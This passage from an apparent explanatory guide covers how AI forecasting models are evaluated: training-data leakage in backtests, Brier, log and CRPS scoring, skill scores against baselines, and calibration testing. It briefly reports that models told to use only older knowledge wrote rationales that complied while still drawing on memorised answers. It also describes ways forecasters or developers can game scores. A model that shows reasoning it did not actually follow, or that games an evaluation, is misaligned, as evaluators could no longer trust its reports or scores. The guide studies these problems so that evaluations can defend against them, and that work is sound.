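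Searching the training data for the answer doesn't rule out a leak either, because later facts can appear under other names. If a developer removes every document that mentions Claude Opus 4.6, the remaining text may still include an engineer's account of an unnamed AI agent that wrote a compiler in early 2026. Cotra raised her forecast partly because of evidence like this, and a model could do the same.

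Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a few months between the model's declared training cutoff and the first question. The release date is a safer limit, as long as the model's weights and instructions haven't changed since.

### How much leakage improves a score

Testers often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that a model can fail this check without any leakage. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, then compared the earlier half with the later half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 Brier points relative to a human crowd. A model's training data is more informative about the period near its cutoff, so its forecasts get worse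 as time passes even without leakage.

Zhang and Stadie also prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate this effect from leakage. If a model's score averages 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff, leakage could have improved that score by anywhere from 0 to 0.85 points. Adding more questions does not narrow this range.

They then assume that leaked information moves each forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the truth. Suppose that, without the leak, a model would have given 20% to an event that happened. Its error would be 0.8 and its Brier score 0.64. If *w* is 0.5, the forecast moves to 60%, the error halves to 0.4 and the score falls to 0.16. In general, the leak multiplies the score by (1 − *w*)², so it removes a fraction *w*(2 − *w*) of it. Knowing the answer would bring the score to zero, so a *w* of 0.5 gives three quarters of that benefit and a *w* of 0.3 gives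 51%.

Leaked answers to a few surprising questions can therefore improve a model's score a lot. Suppose a model forecasts 100 questions without having seen any leaked answers. On 80 of them, it gives 70% to what turns out to be the right answer, scoring 0.09 on each. The other 20 are surprises, such as an unexpected jump in AI revenue, and it gives the right answer only 20%, scoring 0.64 on each.

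- Without leakage, the average is (80 × 0.09 + 20 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.20.
- If leakage pulls the 20 surprises halfway to the truth, the average is (80 × 0.09 + 20 × 0.16) / 100 = 0.104.

On this scale, the Good Judgment Project's ordinary trained teams averaged 0.20 in a question's first week, and its superforecasters averaged 0.125. The comparison is only rough because the questions were different, but leakage on a fifth of the questions has moved the model from the ordinary teams' level to better than the superforecasters'. None of the leaked forecasts exceeds 60%, so they wouldn't look suspicious. If the same leakage had affected a typical fifth of the questions, the score would have improved only to 0.17.

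### Measuring leakage and adjusting for it

Estimating the inflation requires a reference from outside the backtest, and Zhang and Stadie offer two. The first is a reliable cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden rise in error at that date measures the leakage there. The second is another model that has seen none of the outcomes but whose accuracy fades at about the rate the tested model's would without leakage. If the tested model's Brier score worsens by 0.06 after its cutoff and the second model's worsens by 0.02 over the same period, the estimated inflation is 0.04. The tester adds this to the measured Brier score, so 0.15 becomes 0.19.

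To test these methods, researchers deliberately leaked answers into a model. They further trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B on 95 million tokens (word fragments) each, including news-style documents about real forecasting questions. One copy's documents stated the outcomes, and the other's left them out. The researchers randomly assigned each of 988 questions between 0 and 64 documents. On questions with no documents, the two copies scored almost the same. One document improved the Brier score of the copy trained on the outcomes by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

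The formula overestimated the benefit on the hardest questions, where the pull was only about 0.16. At that strength, the score in the worked example would improve from 0.20 to only 0.16, not 0.104. But major AI releases get far more than 64 articles, so the pull on questions about them may well be stronger.

The cutoff method detected the planted leakage but overstated it. It measured a jump of 0.052 in the leaked copy, while the true average improvement was 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the leaked copy lean towards "no" on later questions too. This hurt its scores after the cutoff and enlarged the jump. A tester who treated the jump as the average inflation would have corrected the score by about twice the right amount.

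Zhang and Stadie then applied the methods to current models, using 1,646 questions that resolved between mid-2024 and 2026. They compared four leading models with clean models from other developers, and none of the four showed a significant jump at its own cutoff. They also tested five models against a matched control and found no significant inflation. GPT-5.5 was an exception. Its advantage over forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made before anyone knew the outcomes fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). Compared with other developers' models, the drop was only 0.034 and not significant, so the evidence about GPT-5.5 is suggestive at best.

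They found clearer leakage in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,055 programming problems with known publication dates. Relative to newer models, the success rates of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each dropped by at least 9 percentage points at the model's own cutoff. AI-progress questions are often about benchmark scores, so leakage can inflate both the forecaster's record and the scores being forecast.

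With a sound reference, adjusting the scores can correct a model's average over many questions. It can't recover the individual forecasts, because nobody knows how far leakage moved each one, so the model's calibration without leakage remains unknown. The correction is also imprecise. The smallest inflation that the tests could reliably detect was between about 0.05 and 0.11 points. The models that Tao and colleagues tested trailed prediction markets by 0.018 to 0.046 points, so leakage too small to detect could close that gap.

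The adjustment is even harder for AI-progress questions because few of them resolve close to any one model's cutoff. A major release in the same week as the cutoff could also make forecasts suddenly worse without any leakage, and the cutoff method would count that drop as leakage.

### Tracing leaks to single claims

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) looks for leakage in the reasons a model gives for its forecast. The paper's system splits the rationale into single factual claims and, where necessary, searches for the earliest date each became public. A claim counts as leaked if that date is after the forecast date.

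Some leaked claims hardly affect the forecast, so the system weights each claim by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each contributor adds to a shared result. It shows the model different subsets of the claims and measures how much each claim changes the forecast on average. Suppose a rationale about METR's time horizons, with a forecast date in January 2026, contains three claims. The past doubling rate has a weight of 0.15, a remark about company spending has 0.05, and Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour result has 0.30. Only the last is leaked, so the leaked share is 0.30 out of 0.50, or 60%.

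Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 1,942 questions that resolved before the models' cutoffs and 827 that resolved afterwards. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-35B. Their system, TimeSPEC, discards leaked claims, searches again for older evidence, and bases the final forecast on the question and the verified claims.

| Method | Brier score, older questions | Leaked share, older questions | Leaked share, questions after the cutoff |
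|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to respect the date | 0.195 | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| Instruction and self-review | 0.201 | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Date-filtered search | 0.146 | 13.1% | 16.7% |
| TimeSPEC | 0.161 | 1.8% | 3.7% |

Date-filtered search gave the best score and the most leakage. The model could not have memorised the outcomes of questions after the cutoff, so nearly all of the 16.7% leakage on those questions must have come from the search results. TimeSPEC kept most of the accuracy gain with far less leakage, and the pattern was similar for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

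How much a score drops when leaks are removed depends on how predictable the outcomes were. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen rank shares, as of December 2019, by their returns over the next six months, which included the start of the pandemic. On a scale where chance gives 0.5, it scored 0.724 with date-filtered search and 0.613 with TimeSPEC. On US Supreme Court cases, the score fell only from 0.835 to 0.818. They treat the drop as a measure of contamination, but it may be an overestimate, because TimeSPEC probably throws out some legitimate evidence too. It dates vague claims as late as possible, so "2023" counts as 31 December.

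A forecast can also rely on memorised answers even when its rationale doesn't. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. Almost 99% of the rationales from the three reasoning models complied, yet these models had a larger advantage on questions they could have memorised than the other six did. TimeSPEC has the same weakness because the model that writes the final forecast still has access to what it memorised.

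### What each remedy costs

Telling a model to ignore what it knows is easy, but it does not reliably work. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the instruction removed only 48% of the gap between questions that resolved before the models' cutoffs and questions that resolved after. As Zhang and Stadie's objection implies, some of the remaining 52% could have causes other than the models knowing the answers. But another experiment also suggests that models don't fully follow such instructions. When van Adrichem and colleagues told models that it was a different year, the models stated the new year in 94.6% of cases but changed their verb tenses to match in only 1.7%.

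If testers use only questions that resolve after a model's training cutoff, the model can't have memorised the outcomes. But this leaves few questions, and the fewest for the newest models. To compare several models on the same questions, testers have to use ones that resolve after the latest of the models' cutoffs. Even then, a model's search tool can still return pages that reveal the outcomes.

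Testers can address the search problem by limiting the model's searches to a frozen collection of dated documents. *FutureSim* (2026) uses 7.36 million news articles and *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) about 18.8 million. The model can find only what someone collected, and an article dated too early can still leak the answer. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, is a limited substitute because, according to *TimeWarp* (2026), it has gaps and restricts heavy use. Recording live search results, as Tao and colleagues did, also preserves their original ranking, but the tester has to start before the questions resolve.

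Wang and colleagues combine a frozen archive with live search. A language model that sees neither the question nor the answer checks each web page for later information, and it withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages. A more careful second check of 3,087 pages found 14 leaks that the first check had missed. A filter that knows the answer can withhold legitimate evidence. According to Wang and colleagues, the filter in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) knows the answer, and it once withheld a legitimate prediction about an award because the prediction had come true.

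Researchers can also train a model only on text from before a given date. In *Time Machine GPT*, Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) did this for every year from 2011 to 2022. When they trained their 2022 model further on older text, it kept traces of later knowledge, including the term "COVID-19". Their models had only 117 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The models in *DatedGPT* (2026) have 1.3 billion, and those in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) have up to 4 billion, which brings their general language skills close to those of LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the accuracy of such models as a conservative lower bound. These models are useful for studying leakage, but their scores cannot be used to rate a much stronger current model.

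Only a prospective test closes all three routes, because the outcome does not exist yet when the model answers. ForecastBench, for example, collects forecasts on open questions and scores them later. But a tester may wait months for enough AI-progress questions to resolve, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Backtests are still useful for improving a scaffold quickly, but a rating that people will rely on should come from forecasts recorded in advance.

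### When the cutoff is a handicap

Cutting a model off from later information can also make it look like a worse forecaster than it is. In January 2026, a human forecaster could look up the leading time horizon, which was about five hours. Suppose horizons double twice a year and a model's data ends in January 2025, when the leading horizon on this trend would have been about 1.25 hours. If a tester asks for the horizon at the end of 2026, the model may treat 1.25 hours as the current figure and add a year of growth, which gives 5 hours. Starting from the actual figure of 5 hours, the same method gives 20. The tester might conclude that the model underestimates the pace of AI progress, even though it used the right growth rate.

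Models don't reliably detect when their information is old. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 about workers' exposure to lead, it relied on outdated limits without any warning. Without search, none of the models that Tao and colleagues tested beat a constant forecast of 50%. In Wang and colleagues' tests, search improved all eight models that used it. Tao and colleagues also had a language model diagnose the cases in which forecasts trailed the market most. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading the evidence. This diagnosis depends on that model's judgment, but it suggests that much apparently poor forecasting results from missing recent facts.

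A tester who wants to measure judgment can put recent facts into the question: today's date, the current best score, who measured it, and a few earlier values. Human forecasters should get the same briefing, since an outdated starting figure also misled the people who forecast AI revenue for 2025. Running the model with and without the briefing roughly shows how much of its error came from old information. The tester should write the briefing before the outcome is known, because someone who knows the outcome may unintentionally choose facts that point to it.

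## Scoring accuracy with the Brier score and its relatives

Once the questions have resolved, the tester scores the forecasts. For a yes/no question, the forecast is a probability *p* between 0 and 1, and the outcome *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

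The score comes from weather forecasting. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) added up the squared errors for both possible outcomes, rain and no rain. If a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance and the day stays dry, her error is 0.8 on each outcome, so her score is 1.28, compared with 0.64 if only the error on rain is counted. The Good Judgment Project used this original 0-to-2 version, so its scores need halving before they can be compared with results on the 0-to-1 scale, such as those in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025).

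### Why honest forecasts score best

Brier worried about forecasters "playing the system", which means choosing a forecast for its effect on the score. Some natural-looking scores encourage this, such as one equal to the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, with higher being better. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* applies this rule to the chance of rolling a six. The honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, but 5% scores 0.80, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating.

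The Brier score does not have this flaw. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, she expects a score of:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Her report does not affect the last term, *q*(1 − *q*). The squared term is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so her best report is what she believes. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule.

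The last term is also the score a forecaster should expect even if she knows the true probability. It is 0.21 for an event with a 70% chance and about 0.02 for one with a 2% chance, so a mediocre score can mean that the questions were hard. The community forecasts on Metaculus scored 0.207 on 64 resolved yes/no questions about AI. In response to a claim that this was "near chance", Metaculus staff simulated outcomes as if every community probability were exactly right. The simulated score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

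### Splitting the score into three parts

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score separates into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + outcome uncertainty

To calculate them, the tester groups the forecasts by probability. Suppose a model answers ten questions about whether AI systems will pass benchmark thresholds. It gives an 80% chance of "yes" on five questions, and four of them resolve "yes". It gives a 30% chance on the other five, and one resolves "yes". The squared errors add up to 0.80 for the first group and 0.85 for the second, so the Brier score is 1.65 / 10 = 0.165.

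- **Calibration error** is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened, averaged over all the questions. The 80% group has no gap. The 30% group's events happened 20% of the time, a squared gap of 0.01. The average is 0.005.
- **Discrimination** is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Half of all the events happened, and the groups' frequencies were 80% and 20%, so both squared gaps are 0.09.
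- **Outcome uncertainty** is the overall frequency times one minus that frequency, or 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It depends only on the questions.

The three parts give a Brier score of 0.005 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.165. Someone who answered 50% to all ten questions would be perfectly calibrated, but she would score 0.25 because her forecasts wouldn't distinguish the events that happened from those that didn't.

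Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows more simply where the parts come from. If the tester replaces each forecast with its group's actual frequency, the 30% forecasts become 20% and the score improves from 0.165 to 0.160. This improvement of 0.005 is the calibration error. The corrected forecasts beat a constant 50% forecast by 0.250 − 0.160 = 0.09, which is the discrimination.

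The split matters because, as Zhu and Ebert explain, a statistical correction can fix poor calibration afterwards but cannot improve discrimination. If a tester knew that events a model gives a 30% chance usually happen about 20% of the time, they could adjust its future forecasts. No such adjustment would separate likely events from unlikely ones for a model that always answers 50%.

The calculation is misleading if a model rarely repeats a probability. If all ten forecasts had been different, each group would contain one question and have a frequency of 0% or 100%. Discrimination would then appear perfect, at 0.25, and the calibration error would equal the whole score. Testers usually avoid this by merging nearby probabilities into bins, but then the three parts may not add up exactly to the original score.

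### Better than what?

It is hard to tell whether 0.165 is good without something to compare it with. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports 0.135 for OpenAI's o3, which is better than the 0.149 of one human benchmark and worse than the 0.121 of another. But the questions were different in each case, so these comparisons say little about who forecasts better. Difficulty-adjusted Brier scores try to correct for such differences. A simpler method is to score a reference forecast on the same questions and calculate a skill score:

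skill score = 1 − (forecaster's score / reference score)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, one that only matches the reference scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. The model in the example scores 1 − 0.165/0.25 = 0.34 against a reference that always forecasts 50%.

How good a model's forecasts look depends heavily on the forecasts they are compared with. Suppose that extrapolating past benchmark scores gave a probability of 70% for each of the first five questions and 30% for each of the rest, and that bettors gave 80% and 20%.

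| Reference | Reference's Brier score | Model's skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (50% throughout) | 0.250 | 0.34 |
| Trend extrapolation | 0.170 | 0.03 |
| Market price | 0.160 | −0.03 |

The same ten forecasts score much better than the base rate, barely better than the trend, and slightly worse than the market forecast, which is free to look up. Siegert found a similar effect in forecasts of European summer temperatures, which had been rising. The forecasts' skill was about 0.36 against the historical average but only 0.23 against a reference that used the previous summer's temperature.

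The base rate is a poor baseline for AI-progress questions, because how often AI passes a threshold mostly depends on where the question writers set the thresholds, and nobody knows the frequency until the questions resolve. A no-change forecast is not much better, because benchmark scores usually rise. Based on the figures in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the AI Digest survey's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified missed by 7.1 points. The forecasters look very skilled compared with a no-change forecast from the survey's original starting score of 55%, which would have missed by 25.9 points, but much less skilled compared with one from o3's 71.7%, which would have missed by 9.2.

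Trend extrapolation is probably the best default baseline. It takes little work, uses public data, and is available for most benchmarks and revenue figures. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), similar methods have worked reasonably well in neighbouring fields, but they assume continuity and so cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. A model that beats the trend has therefore added something that extrapolation could not. The tester should publish the extrapolation formula along with the questions, because the choice of starting year can change the slope. The tester should also use the formula's past errors to turn its estimate into probabilities.

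The price in a busy market is a tougher test. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) subtract the model's Brier score from that of the market price at the forecasting deadline. If the market gives 60%, the model gives 80% and the event happens, the model gains 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. A model that copies the price gains zero. They calculate that reliably detecting an average advantage of 0.02 takes about 350 resolved forecasts, far more than the number of AI-progress questions most markets offer at once.

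Subtracting the reference's score also keeps the score proper. Dividing by it generally does not, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Suppose there is one question, the reference forecast is 20%, and the forecaster believes the probability is 50%. The reference's score will be 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not, so dividing by it makes any error she makes count 16 times as much if the event does not happen. She maximises her expected skill score by reporting about 6%. This distortion becomes negligible over many independent questions, and it never arises against a constant 50% forecast, whose score is always 0.25.

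Some benchmarks score models against people's forecasts instead of outcomes. Until a market question resolves, ForecastBench scores models by their squared distance from the crowd's latest forecast. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) uses a "modified" Brier score that compares a model's confidence with a figure derived from the Metaculus community's forecast, even though the questions have resolved. These scores measure agreement with the crowd, so a model that correctly forecast faster AI progress than the crowd did could score poorly.

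Scores with similar names can also have different formulas. The "Brier skill score" in *FutureSim* is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors on all the answers, with no reference forecast, and a model that abstains gets 0. Wang and colleagues report a Brier Index, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) defines as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). On this index, a constant forecast of 50% gets 50, and the model in the ten-question example gets 59.

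### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score, or log score, depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In the version where lower is better, it is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. It is also proper. A forecaster who gave 80% to the right answer scores 0.22, and one who gave it 20% scores 1.61. If she gave it 0%, her score is infinite, and her average stays infinite however well she forecasts afterward.

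The log score therefore penalizes confident misses much more than the Brier score does. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by only 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it does not. In the ten-question example, the model's average log score is 0.51, compared with 0.69 for a constant 50% forecast. If the model had given 99.9% instead of 80% to the one event in the first group that failed to happen, its average log score would have risen to 1.04, much worse than the constant forecast's. Its Brier score would have risen only from 0.165 to 0.201, still better than the constant forecast's 0.25.

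The log score's sensitivity to errors near 0% and 100% is useful for unlikely but important milestones, where Brier penalties are tiny. Suppose an AI breakthrough has a true chance of 2% and a forecaster says 0.1%. The expected log penalty for this error is about half as large as for saying 50% when the true chance is 70%, but the expected Brier penalty is less than a hundredth as large. Metaculus says it uses log scores for this reason, because it wants good forecasts of events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%.

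Under the logarithmic score, one badly worded question or one careless forecast of 100% can decide a whole comparison. Metaculus prevents infinite scores by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. A tester who uses this score for models needs to announce such a limit in advance, because it determines the largest possible penalty for a single forecast.

### Scoring a forecast of a number

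Suppose a forecaster predicts what the best score on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, will be at the end of 2025. Her 10th percentile is 45%, her median is 62%, and her 90th percentile is 80%. The actual best score was 82%.

Quantile loss scores each of these values separately. For the quantile at level α, every point by which the outcome exceeds the forecast costs α, and every point by which it falls short costs 1 − α. Her losses are:

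- 10th percentile: 0.1 × (82 − 45) = 3.7
- median: 0.5 × (82 − 62) = 10.0
- 90th percentile: 0.9 × (82 − 80) = 1.8

The average loss is 5.2. A more confident forecaster with the same median but percentiles of 58% and 66% would have had losses of 2.4, 10.0 and 14.4, an average of 8.9. If the outcome had been 62%, the confident forecaster would have done better, with an average loss of 0.3 against 1.2.

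The unequal penalties make honest forecasts score best on average. Raising a 90th-percentile forecast by one point lowers the penalty by 0.9 if the outcome is higher and raises it by 0.1 if the outcome is lower. The expected changes cancel when the outcome has a 10% chance of being higher, which is the definition of a 90th percentile.

Testers who ask for an 80% range instead of quantiles can use the interval score, which is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome misses it. The wide range above scores 35 + 20 = 55 and the narrow one 8 + 160 = 168. Counting how often the ranges contain the outcome is not enough. In a simulation by Gneiting and Raftery, two methods both produced 95% intervals that contained the outcome about 95% of the time. One had slightly narrower intervals on average but a worse interval score, because its intervals shrank to a point when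 uncertainty was greatest.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the standard way to score a model's forecast when it gives a full probability distribution. It treats the forecast as a yes/no forecast at every possible threshold and adds up the Brier scores. Suppose the forecast for Cybench is a normal distribution with a mean of 62 and a standard deviation of 10. It implies a 79% chance that the benchmark score will be 70 or lower. The actual score was 82, so the Brier score at that threshold is 0.79², or 0.62. At a threshold of 90, the forecast correctly gives a nearly 100% chance that the benchmark score will be 90 or lower, so the Brier score is close to zero.

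For a normal forecast with standard deviation σ, there is a formula for the total:

CRPS = σ [*z*(2Φ(*z*) − 1) + 2φ(*z*) − 1/√π]

In this formula, *z* is the distance from the mean to the outcome in standard deviations, and Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal curve. The result is in the same units as the forecast, here percentage points, and lower is better.

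| Forecast | CRPS if the outcome is 82 | CRPS if the outcome is 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 62 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean 62, standard deviation 10 | 14.5 | 2.3 |
| Mean 62, standard deviation 20 | 12.0 | 4.7 |

The CRPS of a single-number forecast is the size of its error, so a tester can compare a model's full distribution directly with a simple extrapolation. The widest forecast in the table gives almost a 3% chance to impossible scores above 100%, so a distribution that stops at 100% would be better.

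The log score for a numerical forecast uses only the probability density at the outcome, so it gives no credit for being close. It also penalises overconfidence more than the CRPS does. Alongside its community forecast, Metaculus produces a second forecast that gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result towards the extremes. On yes/no questions about AI, this second forecast had a better Brier score than the community's (0.182 against 0.207, where lower is better). On numerical questions, its CRPS was slightly worse (0.103 against 0.096) and its log score was more clearly worse. Both forecasts had a better CRPS than one that spread its probability evenly, which scored 0.172.

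Log scores for numerical forecasts can be gamed on benchmarks. A test with 300 problems can only produce scores that are multiples of a third of a percentage point, so a model could greatly improve its log score by putting tall, narrow spikes of density on those values. According to Gneiting and Raftery, this problem emerged in a 2005 forecasting competition. The CRPS does not reward such spikes.

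### Percentage points or log-odds

The choice of scale can also change which of two forecasters ranks higher. Suppose a benchmark score ends at 90%, after Ana forecast 84% and Ben forecast 95%. Ben ranks higher in percentage points, because he missed by 5 and Ana missed by 6. But Ana ranks higher if the tester compares failure rates by ratio. The actual failure rate was 10%, so her implied 16% was off by a factor of 1.6, and Ben's implied 5% was off by a factor of 2.

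Log-odds capture this difference by stretching the scale near 0% and 100%. The log-odds of a score *s* are ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)). The outcome is 2.20 on this scale, Ana's forecast is 1.66 and Ben's is 2.94. Ana's error is 0.54 and Ben's is 0.75, so Ana's forecast is more accurate by this measure.

Measuring errors in log-odds instead of percentage points changes how the real forecasts for 2025 compare. In percentage points, the median forecast for OSWorld (60%, with an outcome of 72.6%) was much worse than the one for SWE-bench Verified, with an error of 12.6 against 7.1. In log-odds, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.57 and 0.55.

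Log-odds make sense when progress follows an S-shaped curve, because the last few points are then the hardest to gain. They are less suitable when mislabelled problems put the real ceiling well below 100%, and they are infinite at exactly 0% or 100%. For revenue and time horizons, which can grow many times over, the logarithm of the value is usually better than the value itself. On the survey's question about annualised AI revenue, the median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. A forecast of $44.8 billion would have had the same error in dollars, but it would have been off by a factor of only 1.5, compared with 1.9 for the median forecast. The tester should choose the scale before seeing the forecasts.

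### Choosing a score

Even proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of an event with a true chance of 70%, for which one forecaster says 90% and another says 51%. The Brier score favours the 51% forecast, while the spherical score, another proper rule, favours the 90% forecast. The tester therefore has to decide in advance which mistakes matter most.

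| Purpose | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| A general record on yes/no questions | Brier score, with its three parts |
| Warnings about unlikely but serious events | Log score, with a stated limit on extreme probabilities |
| Benchmark scores, revenue or adoption | CRPS, or quantile loss if the model gives only a few quantiles |
| Whether a model adds to what is already known | Difference in Brier score or CRPS from a trend or market price |

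Trading profit is a poor substitute for any of these scores. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov note that it depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk as well as accuracy. They cite an experiment in which six leading models traded real money. Every model lost at least 16% on one market, but the average loss on another was only 1.1%.

### When only the winner is rewarded

Proper scores encourage honesty only if forecasters care about their average score, but many care about being first. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results said he had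 modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. The title of superforecaster went to the top 2%, so the original tournament created some of the same incentive.

Correlated questions make exaggeration more attractive. Suppose 20 equally good forecasters answer ten AI questions that will all resolve yes if progress is fast and no otherwise, and all of them believe that fast progress has a 30% chance. An honest forecaster has about a 5% chance of winning. One who answers 99% to every question has a 30% chance of winning, although her expected Brier score is much worse, at 0.69 instead of 0.21. The log score's heavy penalties do not deter her, because finishing last is no worse for her than finishing second. A developer could enter several versions of a model, some tuned for fast progress and some for slow, and advertise whichever won.

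Forecasters can use a different trick on numerical questions. If everyone else gives the same median, a forecaster who moves hers slightly to one side will be closest for almost every outcome on that side. With quantile loss or the CRPS, she can also narrow her distribution and hope the outcome falls near its center.

Forecasters can also choose which questions to answer. Scoring people relative to the crowd removes the advantage of picking easy questions, but *Scoring Rules* notes that it encourages them to answer only where they think they know more than the crowd. Karger and colleagues require models to answer every question. They replace any missing forecast with the crowd's forecast on market questions and with 50% on the rest.

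Milestone questions give forecasters who can update their answers another way to game the score, because these questions can resolve early only as yes. If the score covered only the days before resolution, a forecaster could start near 100% and lower her answer as the deadline approached. Her probability would be high if the milestone was reached early, and low for at least part of the period if it wasn't reached by the deadline. Metaculus removes this advantage by averaging over the whole planned period and counting the days after an early resolution as zero.

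Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can always make honesty the best strategy. They propose a lottery in which all forecasters start with an equal chance of winning, which then rises or falls with how far their score is from the average of the others. Honesty is the best strategy in this lottery because a better expected score always gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. The method requires a score with a limit, such as the Brier score, which rules out the pure log score. Metaculus instead divides its prize money among many forecasters, in proportion to the square of each one's total score relative to the others. It considers this "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions, which may not be true of a set of AI-progress questions.

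## Testing calibration, and how many questions that takes

The usual test of calibration is a graph called a calibration curve. The tester sorts a model's forecasts into groups with similar probabilities and plots each group as one point. The point's horizontal position is the group's average forecast probability, and its vertical position is the share of the group's events that happened. With unlimited questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have every point on the diagonal.

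### Drawing the curve

Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions about AI progress, 20 at each of five probabilities.

| Stated probability | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Range expected if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 of 20 | 5% | 0% to 23% |
| 30% | 4 of 20 | 20% | 10% to 50% |
| 50% | 10 of 20 | 50% | 28% to 72% |
| 70% | 16 of 20 | 80% | 50% to 90% |
| 90% | 19 of 20 | 95% | 77% to 100% |

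The last column gives the error bars. If a forecaster is calibrated at probability *p*, the observed frequency in a group of *n* unrelated questions has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) and falls within 1.96 standard deviations of *p* about 95% of the time. That range is rough for small groups when *p* is near 0% or 100%, where an exact binomial calculation is better.

This model's curve is steeper than the diagonal because its 70% events happened more often than stated and its 30% events less often. The model is underconfident, meaning that its forecasts are too close to 50%. An overconfident model has a curve flatter than the diagonal. If a curve lies entirely above the diagonal, events happen more often than the model expects, so if "yes" always stands for faster progress, the model underestimates the pace of AI. The questions need consistent wording for this to show. If half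 of them ask whether AI will miss a threshold, such a model's forecasts will be too high on those questions and too low on the rest, and the errors can cancel within each group of forecasts.

Milestone questions that resolve early almost always resolve as yes, so they can also push the calibration curve upwards. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* therefore leaves questions out until their scheduled date.

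All five points in the table lie within their error bars, so the model may be perfectly calibrated. A more sensitive test pools the 100 forecasts and checks only whether they are too close to 50% or too far from it. Even this test gives a p-value of about 0.11, which means a calibrated forecaster would stray at least this far about 11% of the time.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the curve into one number. It is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, with each group weighted by its number of forecasts:

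ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |stated probabilityₖ − observed frequencyₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of forecasts in group *k* and *N* is the total. The gaps in the table are 5, 10, 0, 10 and 5 points, so the ECE is 6 points. The ECE uses absolute gaps, while the calibration part of the Brier score squares them.

The ECE depends heavily on how the tester groups the forecasts, even when the model and the outcomes stay the same. If the tester puts all 100 forecasts into a single group, the average forecast is 50% and half the events happened, so the ECE is zero. If the forecasts had differed slightly, say 69.8% and 70.1% instead of 70%, and the tester had given each its own group, the ECE would be about 31 points.

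Luck also inflates the ECE, because gaps in either direction add to it. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the same 100 forecasts would have an average ECE of about 7 points, more than the model's 6. With 10,000 questions, the average would be about 0.7 points. An ECE therefore means little on its own, and two models' ECEs are comparable only if they are based on the same number of questions and the same grouping rule.

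### What calibration leaves out

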